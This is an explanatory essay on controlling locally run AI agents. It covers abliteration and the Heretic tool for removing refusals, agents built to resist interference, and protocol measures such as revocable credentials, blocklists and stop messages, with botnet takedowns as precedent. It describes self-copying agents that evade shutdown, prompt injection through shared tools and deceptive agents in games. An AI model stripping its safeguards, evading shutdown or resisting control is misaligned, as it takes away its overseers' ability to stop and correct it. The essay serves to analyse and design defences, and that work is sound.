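People who want a model that won't refuse can often download one. A common way to make one is abliteration, which alters a model's weights to remove its tendency to refuse. The method builds on a 2024 paper by Andrew Arditi and colleagues, who found that a small part of a model's internal workings could determine whether it refused a request. WYSU (2026), a US public radio station, reported in May that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024.

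Stokel-Walker (2026) gives a July count of more than 6,500 models in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article for the AI news publication Transformer. The count includes models tagged "uncensored" or "heretic" as well as "abliterated", so comparing it with the May figure would not give a reliable growth rate. Heretic is a free tool that removes safeguards automatically. In an investigation by the Financial Times and the research group Alice, summarised by the law firm Akerman, this took less than ten minutes on an ordinary laptop. Heretic's creator reports that people have used it to make more than 3,500 models, which have been downloaded 13 million times in total. One person can download many models, and most people who download them may do nothing harmful with them.

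Hugging Face bans models designed for unauthorised access or malicious code, but an abliterated model is not necessarily designed for either. In early October the site removed a version of GLM-5.3 its uploader had labelled "abliterated for offensive cyber". Stokel-Walker found other models from the same uploader still available in November, including another modified GLM-5.3 and an "unrestricted" Kimi K3.1 Pro. The uploader claims that the remaining GLM-5.3 model refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. Gizmodo reports that a Palo Alto startup has also released a version of GLM-5.3 without many of the usual safeguards and promotes it for offensive hacking.

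Removing these pages would not recall any copies, but it could put off people who can't modify a model themselves. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker there is a gap between a determined criminal removing safeguards and a website distributing such models to everyone. Heretic has narrowed that gap considerably.

The number of modified models is also a weak measure of added danger. In CAISI's tests, the original GLM-5.2 attempted every exploit task that came without an explanation, so an attacker might gain little by removing its safeguards. Few people who download the modified Kimi K3.1 Pro could run it, since it needs about as much hardware as Kimi K3.

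### Whether the predicted wave of attacks arrived

If open-weight models had greatly increased the harm from hacking, some of that harm should be visible even when nobody can tell which model an attacker used. Lambert uses this reasoning to test earlier warnings. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April, the podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals got hold of it. In Lambert's view, GLM-5.3, whose weights are public, later reached that level of hacking ability.

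Lambert's October 30 reassessment followed a week that some called "Black October", when researchers disclosed many critical flaws, including one in the software-development platform GitLab. He cites a report that emergency security teams were under strain, and takes that strain as a sign that the system is working. The disruption so far has mostly affected companies that run large digital products. He distinguishes their extra work from a failure of public infrastructure, and says he is not a security expert.

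The surge in disclosures is weak evidence about open-weight models, because defenders with closed models also find flaws, and disclosure is often the first step towards a fix. The absence of widespread infrastructure failures is more informative, because people would notice those whatever tools the attackers used. It counts against the prediction of immediate disaster, but many small thefts and frauds may still have gone unattributed.

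### People who build agents to resist interference

Some developers deliberately make agents hard for anyone to control. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) draws on interviews with 13 people who had experience of "self-sovereign" agents, which hold their own cryptocurrency keys and act without human approval. Most interviewees were developers or founders at blockchain companies, and a few were researchers. The interviews included questions about what would happen if something went wrong. The paper also analyses ten public talks and panels, with speakers including Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin.

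Many interviewees were drawn to agents mainly because agents are hard to interfere with. They distrusted companies and individual owners more than they distrusted the software. One said investors trust an agent that holds its own keys because no person can suddenly sell off its assets. Another had built an agent inside a sealed chip and said even its developer had no access to its email or Twitter account. When owners give up access to protect investors, they also lose an easy way to stop the agent.

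The agents still depended on other people. One interviewee did not consider them truly decentralised, because the models don't run on a blockchain and the agents interact through centralised platforms. The agent in the sealed chip needed an email provider and Twitter, and either company could have closed its account. Hu and colleagues add that the provider of a hosted model has a "kill-switch", and they see open-weight models as a way to escape it.

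Developers could also give up only part of their control. The developer who used the sealed chip, who works for a company that sells such infrastructure, described several ways to govern an agent's updates and execution. One person can hold the key, several people can share it, or members of an organisation can vote under rules on a blockchain. Truth Terminal's creator considered putting its assets in a charitable trust with a board to guide it. Hu and colleagues recommend building in "flexible fail-safes".

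The researchers recruited interviewees by contacting known developers and asking for referrals, so the sample consists largely of people who already favoured such agents. Fraudsters, who have no reason to share a key with anyone, would not have responded to an interview request.

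## Protocol design proposals and the record of botnet takedowns

A protocol can change how everyone else treats the fraudster's agent, even though it can't switch off the model in the fraudster's house. Suppose many plumbing firms now let agents receive and pay their invoices over a shared protocol. The fraudster's agent joins from a home computer and starts sending false invoices, and one of the firms complains.

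The protocol's designers could have prepared for this by giving each agent an identity that an issuer can revoke, listing agents in a registry, setting conditions for joining, limiting how much an agent may send, sharing a list of agents to avoid, or defining a message for ordering an agent to stop. The table shows how each measure affects a local agent that obeys the rules, one that ignores them, and one that returns under a new identity.

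| Measure | The agent obeys | The agent ignores the rule | The agent returns under a new identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revocable identity | It stops when the issuer cancels its credential, and resumes if the issuer restores it | It keeps sending, but firms that check the credential refuse it | Firms accept it again once an issuer gives it a new credential |
| Registry | It stays off the list and gains no new contacts | It keeps its old contacts and can publish its address elsewhere | It looks like a newcomer unless the registry links the two identities |
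| Admission rule | It proves who its owner is, or pays a fee, and joins | It can't join, but can still send emails and use websites | It must meet the condition again |
| Rate limit | It slows down | Receivers discard the excess | It gets a fresh allowance |
| Shared blocklist | It stops while its owner appeals | Firms that use the list refuse it, and others don't | It is off the list until somebody reports it again |
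| Stop message | It ends the task | It carries on | It carries on, and the message names an identity it no longer uses |

In the third column, the agent's own software imposes no restraints, so any remaining protection comes from other people's software refusing to interact with the agent. The last column depends mostly on how hard it is to get a new identity.

### Revocable identities

When the agent sends an invoice, it attaches a credential that an issuer has signed. The firm's agent checks the signature, then checks whether the issuer has since revoked the credential. The second check matters because a credential can have a valid signature and still be unusable, as *OpenAgenet* (2026) points out in its proposed design for agent networks. In that design, news of a revocation may pass through a blockchain, a central platform's records, an indexing service and each node's stored copy. A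 firm's agent with an out-of-date copy would go on paying, so the design has every check report where the status came from and how recent it is.

Credentials that expire quickly reduce this problem. In *Beyond DNS*, Raskar, Chari and colleagues (2025) propose an index of agents called NANDA, with credentials that last less than five minutes. If the issuer stops renewing a credential, the agent can use it for five minutes at most. At the earlier rate of 1,200 invoices a day, the agent would send about four more, whereas a credential valid for a day could allow all 1,200. NANDA also publishes status lists that receivers can consult, according to *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (2025). Reid and colleagues warn that quick expiry suits long-running agents poorly. They add that nobody can reliably broadcast a revocation without a central provider that is in touch with everyone who might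 check the credential.

An agent may also have passed some of its authority to others. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that revoking an agent's authority should invalidate every credential derived from it, including those of agents it has hired. This works even if the agent resists, because whoever receives the credentials refuses them. *VERA* (2026) proposes a narrower revocation that cancels only one delegation. A bookkeeping agent shared by two firms would then keep working for one firm after the other withdrew, but a harmful agent with several sponsors would also stay active until all of them withdrew.

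The two main protocols differ in how firmly they require such checks. A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires an agent to authenticate each request it receives, but lets the agent set its own policy on what the caller may do. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional in MCP. A tool that uses it must refuse invalid or expired tokens and accept only tokens issued for that tool, so cancelling one token doesn't affect the agent's access to other tools. A new client identity can also be easy to create, because one permitted method lets a client identify itself by a web address where it publishes a description of itself. A user may still have to log in and approve the access, and a tool's owner who wants more control can require clients to register in advance.

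### Registries and admission rules

Removing an agent from a registry makes it harder to find, but usually doesn't disconnect it from agents that have already found it. In NANDA, for example, two connected agents don't need the index again until their session expires. The fraudster's agent could therefore keep dealing with firms it had already contacted.

A2A has no standard registry. A2A Protocol's *agent discovery*, an older page from the project, leaves the method of registration outside the protocol, and Ghumare confirms that version 1.0 still leaves the choice of catalogue to developers. If one catalogue removes an agent, the others don't have to follow. A provider can also skip catalogues and publish an Agent Card on its own website. The provider may sign the card, but Ghumare stresses that a signature protects only the card's integrity. A fraudster can also sign a card, so the receiver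 must decide separately whether to trust the signer.

The Agent Network Protocol is even more open. Chang and colleagues designed it so that others can find any agent that publishes a description in the right format, and a caller needs only a domain name to retrieve the directory of agents there. The IETF's *AI Agent Discovery* (2026), a draft survey from the internet's main standards body, observes that discovery systems serve situations that differ mainly in how much trust they assume, which depends on who controls which agents others can find.

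Some registries have no owner. *Fetch.ai* (2025) describes the Almanac, a registry that runs as a smart contract (a program on a blockchain). Hu and Rong explain that nobody, including the person who deployed it, can change or end a smart contract unless its code allows this. Whether anyone can remove a harmful agent from such a registry may therefore depend on what its developers decided before launch.

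Admission rules are meant to make new identities hard to obtain. Reid and colleagues cite research on Moltbook, a social network for agents, that could identify only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents, or roughly 88 agents per person. They suggest limiting each person to one root credential and linking every agent to its owner. This is the strongest answer to the last column of the table, but the checks are costly and hard to do on a large scale.

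The Almanac charges a registration fee instead, which *Fetch.ai* presents as a defence against mass fake identities. A fee works better against abuses that need many identities than against those that need only a few. If each identity brings in five payments of $300 before somebody reports it, the fee would have to exceed $1,500 to make the fraud unprofitable, and the honest accountant would never pay that. A $10 fee could still deter someone who needed a thousand fake identities to praise one agent, because they would have to pay $10,000 before earning anything.

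Another approach is to test newcomers. *Agentic Peer-to-Peer Networks* (2026) simulates a network whose registry contains misleading listings. Agents probe a candidate before relying on it and switch to another if it fails. The paper calls the simulation a sensitivity study of the design rather than a benchmark of real systems. Tests like these could expose an agent that exaggerates its skills, but they would help little against the fraudster's agent, which would pass because it can write invoices well.

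### Rate limits and shared blocklists

A rate limit is useful against an agent that floods one target. Each plumbing firm could accept at most ten invoices a day from any one sender, but this would do little to stop the fraudster, whose agent sends only one invoice to each firm. The firms would have to pool their counts to detect this pattern. With a pooled limit of ten a day, the fraudster would need 120 identities to send 1,200 invoices in a day, so the limit's effectiveness depends on how hard the admission rule makes it to get that many identities.

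Limits help more when the operator wants them. Reid and colleagues recommend that organisations cap how often their own agents act, how much they consume and how often they call tools. The fraudster wouldn't install such caps, but they would contain the accountant's agent after hidden instructions on a web page had taken it over, even before anyone noticed.

Peer-to-peer networks already have a form of local blocklist. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) notes that LibP2P and GossipSub, two widely used tools for building such networks, include peer scoring. Each computer in a GossipSub network keeps its own scores and ignores neighbours whose scores fall too low, so no central party has to act. But the scores mostly measure how well a computer passes on messages, so a computer that reliably delivers false invoices could score well.

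Firms could cover this gap by sharing reports of harm, so that the second firm wouldn't have to discover for itself what the first already knows. But sharing also gives people a reason to manipulate the reports. Reid and colleagues describe how one agent could use several identities to vouch for another, and the same method would work for falsely accusing a competitor. They add that language models tend to overweight praise when summarising reports about an agent, so warnings may get lost. They found no deployed reputation system that solves both problems.

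### Stop messages

In A2A, whoever gave an agent a task can ask the agent to cancel it. The specification says the agent will try, but "success is not guaranteed", since the task may already have finished or reached a stage where it can't stop. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) explains that the agent must first check that the caller has access to the task. A plumbing firm that receives a false invoice didn't assign the task, so it has no right to cancel it.

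Model Context Protocol gives the power to cancel a request mainly to the client that made it. The tool should then stop work, but may ignore the message if it doesn't recognise the request, has already finished or can't cancel. A tool may send a cancellation only to close a subscription, so an owner who discovers that the agent calling the tool is committing fraud can't use one to stop it, but can refuse its next request. Model Context Protocol (2026) also recommends a maximum time for every request, which limits how long a misbehaving client or server can tie up the other.

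These functions let a customer cancel a job, so they do little against an agent that is itself the customer, as the fraudster's agent is when it searches a company register. A protocol could add an emergency stop message that any victim can send, but the fraudster could delete the code that responds to it, and pranksters could use it to halt honest agents.

### Networks where nobody can enforce a shutdown

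In their August 2026 framework, Reid and colleagues divide agent systems into three tiers by how much governance the agents share. In the first, one organisation governs every agent and can stop any of them. In the second, several organisations follow agreed rules. In the third, which they call open environments, agents meet over public infrastructure, and no central party has the authority to require identities or "enforce shutdown across deployments".

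The invoice network would belong to the second tier if a trade association ran it and could expel members, and to the third if anybody could join. The framework's most serious third-tier example is a group of agents that copy themselves, obtain computing power and evade shutdown. The organisation that first deployed them may believe it has switched them off. Once they are outside that organisation's control, nobody has the authority to halt them all.

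Failures that spread through shared tools are also hard to halt on an open network. Suppose hundreds of firms' agents use the same currency converter, and an attacker hides instructions in its answers. Each firm can disconnect its own agents, and the registry can withdraw the tool, but no single operator can stop the spread everywhere. Reid and colleagues point to working models in other fields, such as the circuit breakers that pause stock markets. They found that no standards body had brought operators together to build an equivalent for agents, and that it was unclear what legal protection an operator would have after triggering a halt.

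Identity has a similar gap. Commercial platforms can issue credentials to their own agents but have no incentive to issue them to agents they don't control, and people who host their own agents have no comparable issuer. The framework compares this with web encryption, which became nearly universal after Let's Encrypt began issuing free certificates automatically, but nobody has built an equivalent for agents.

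This supports the critics' view of today's open networks, though the framework attributes the problem more to missing institutions, which can be created, than to local models. According to the framework, shared identity systems and circuit breakers should be cheaper to build now than after large populations of agents have settled into other habits. The framework excludes failures in which a person breaks agreed rules, so it doesn't evaluate its proposals against someone like the fraudster. It also presents the open-environment failures as possibilities, not forecasts.

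### What refusal can achieve and what it costs

For an organisation whose agents enter an open network, the framework's main advice is to treat unknown agents as untrusted and to limit which ones its own agents deal with. How much this reduces harm depends on how many others do the same. Suppose there are a million small firms and 90% of them refuse agents without a good credential. If the fraudster can't tell which firms check, 120 of the day's 1,200 invoices get through. If the fraudster can tell, all 1,200 can go to the 100,000 unprotected firms, and it would take about 83 days to invoice each of them once. A2A's Agent Cards list the authentication an agent requires, so a fraudster probably could tell. The first firms to adopt checks would therefore protect themselves but shift much of the fraud to others, and total harm would fall once unprotected firms became scarce.

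Refusal also requires agents to recognise whom to refuse, and the evidence suggests they do this poorly. Reid and colleagues cite WOLF, a test based on the party game Werewolf, in which players try to identify a hidden enemy. Agents playing the deceiver won 70% of games, although the game is roughly even for competent human players. In other research they cite, adding one persuasive hostile agent to a debate lowered the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. These figures come from games and debates and may not apply to invoices, but they do suggest that a firm should rely on a fixed check, such as a credential or a matching order, before its agent talks to a stranger.

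Protocols offer little help with judging content, so a false invoice in the correct format would pass their checks. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) examined 18 agent protocols and found increasingly mature support for delivering and formatting messages, but limited means of verifying what the messages mean.

Wider refusal would also hurt honest users. If one agent in a thousand were fraudulent, a blocklist that caught 90% of those but wrongly listed 1% of honest agents would block 90 fraudulent agents and 999 honest ones out of 100,000. The fraudster expects to lose identities and has others ready, but an honest business may have only one and could lose its customers while it appeals. The blocklist might still be worthwhile if a listing only triggered a second check, such as a phone call before payment.

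Checking credentials can expose who deals with whom. If a firm's agent asks the issuer about every invoice, the issuer learns who the firm's suppliers are. Downloading a status list reveals less, and *VERA* proposes that receivers check evidence they already hold. NANDA can hide who is looking up an agent, which its designers estimate adds 30 to 60 milliseconds. These methods could avoid much of the surveillance, but pooled rate limits would be harder to reconcile with privacy because somebody has to count each sender's messages.

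Complete anonymity also has drawbacks. *A Perspective on Decentralizing AI*, by Singh, Lu and colleagues, aims to coordinate billions of personal agents without creating a "surveillance state", but acknowledges that anonymity lets malicious participants do damage without being accountable. It proposes that a network of well-resourced "super-nodes" enforce safeguards. Whoever ran those nodes would have much of the power that decentralisation was meant to remove.

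The holder of a list can abuse it by removing a competitor, a critic or anyone a government dislikes. *OpenAgenet* would require each change of status to come from an authorised party and to record the reason and time. This makes abuse easier to prove but doesn't rule it out, and a business that nobody will deal with may fail before it can prove anything. Competing lists reduce this danger because a firm can switch to a fairer one, but a fraudster can also look for firms that use the most lenient list. A protocol that makes it very easy to exclude harmful agents will also make it very easy to exclude unpopular ones.

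### How investigators stopped botnets

No large network of harmful local agents exists yet to test these ideas on. The nearest historical comparison is the botnet, a group of computers that malware has placed under one operator's control, usually without their owners' knowledge. Like local agents, bots run on machines that no AI or cloud provider can switch off. They fetch commands from the operator's servers in a centralized botnet and pass commands to one another in a peer-to-peer botnet.

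The sizes in the table are investigators' estimates, which used different methods.

| Botnet | Structure | Estimated size | Main action against it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rustock | Central | About 1 million computers | March 2011: Microsoft and US marshals seized its servers | It did not recover |
| Emotet | Central | 1.6 million computers over about ten months | January 2021: police from eight countries took over its servers | It returned in November 2021 |
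| Kelihos | Peer-to-peer | About 40,000 computers in 2011, over 100,000 in 2012 | Takedowns in 2011, 2012 and 2017 | New versions followed the first two; the third coincided with its operator's arrest |
| ZeroAccess | Peer-to-peer | About 1.9 million computers in 2013 | December 2013: Microsoft and police blocked servers it used for advertising fraud | The fraud stopped, then resumed on a much smaller scale |
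| GameOver Zeus | Peer-to-peer | 500,000 to 1 million computers | June 2014: an international operation took over its communications | The network did not recover; a successor dropped the peer-to-peer design |
| Mozi | Peer-to-peer | Over 1.5 million devices in total | August 2023: somebody sent a shutdown command | Activity collapsed |

The most instructive case is GameOver Zeus, a botnet that appeared in 2011, stole banking passwords and spread ransomware. The FBI put the losses at more than $100 million. Earlier attempts to take over the network had failed. The 2014 operation succeeded by redirecting the bots' traffic to substitute servers under a court order, which cut the criminals off from the bots. Courts also ordered domain registries and internet providers to block the bots' fallback addresses.

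In July 2014, the US Justice Department reported that nearly all active bots were communicating only with the substitute server. The number of infected computers had fallen by 31%, so most of the malware was still running six weeks after the takedown, but cut off from its operators. The United States charged Evgeniy Bogachev as the network's leader but had still not arrested him ten years later, so the takedown didn't depend on catching him.

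Arrests don't always stop a network either. Chinese police reportedly detained Mozi's creators in 2021, but infected devices kept spreading the malware for two more years. Then someone who held the network's signing key sent the bots a command to shut down. The security company ESET suggested that the sender was either the creators or the Chinese authorities. The shutdown is the clearest example of a stop message working on a peer-to-peer network, and it worked because the bots accepted commands from whoever held the key.

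Botnets with a central design generally gave investigators fewer things to seize, but taking them down didn't guarantee a lasting result, as Emotet's return shows. Peer-to-peer botnets took more preparation to disrupt, and more cooperation between companies, courts and police, but investigators still disrupted several of the largest. These six well-known cases show that a network without a central server can be stopped, but they can't establish a success rate, because investigators publicise their successes more than their failures.

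None of these operators agreed to follow any rules, but the design of ordinary internet protocols still affected what investigators could do. Domain name registries can suspend or redirect a name, so courts could order them to do so. Refusal of service by other networks also worked for a while. In November 2008, two internet providers disconnected McColo, a California hosting company that housed the command servers of several botnets, and worldwide spam fell by roughly two thirds. Spam recovered within months as the operators found other hosts, which is about what one would expect from enforcement by refusal when some companies are still willing to take the business.

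### Where agents differ from bots

Cutting the GameOver Zeus bots off from their operators worked because the bots depended on them for orders. An agent with its own model and a standing goal would keep working without its operator. If an email company closes its account, for example, the agent may try another provider a minute later, whereas an ordinary bot fails until somebody changes its instructions.

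Some older malware also spread without orders. The worm Conficker infected millions of computers from late 2008, and a coalition of companies and researchers blocked most of the addresses it used to fetch instructions. Researchers still counted hundreds of thousands of infected machines about ten years later. Those machines did relatively little harm because the worm could spread on its own but needed instructions to do most other things. A copy of a capable agent could do those things without instructions.

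Botnets also differ from locally run agents in who owns the machine. Bots run on other people's computers, and the owners want them gone. Internet providers could warn victims of GameOver Zeus, and many cleaned their machines. A fraudster who installed an agent on their own computer will not remove it. However, agents have fewer machines to infect, because a cheap home router could run Mozi but not a capable language model.

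Malware such as LameHug is the closest match to a centrally commanded bot, because it has nothing to run if its hosted model stops supplying commands. In the DeepSeek campaign, the agent chose its own targets, so blocking Telegram alone might not have ended an attack in progress. Cutting off the agent's access to the model would have interrupted the attack, at least until the attacker connected another model.

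Agents that divide up work can resemble a peer-to-peer botnet even when each has its own model. Permanently closing the message board would have made the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face less effective, though each could still have acted alone. Palisade's self-copying agents are more like Conficker. The copies didn't need orders, so taking over a command channel would have had no effect.

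The fraudster's agent is the least like a bot. The most relevant precedent for it is probably the action against ZeroAccess, which left most of the infected machines alone and blocked the servers that turned their activity into money. The equivalent against false invoices is to close the email accounts that send them and freeze the bank accounts that collect the payments. In the imagined invoice network, checking credentials before payment could also help.
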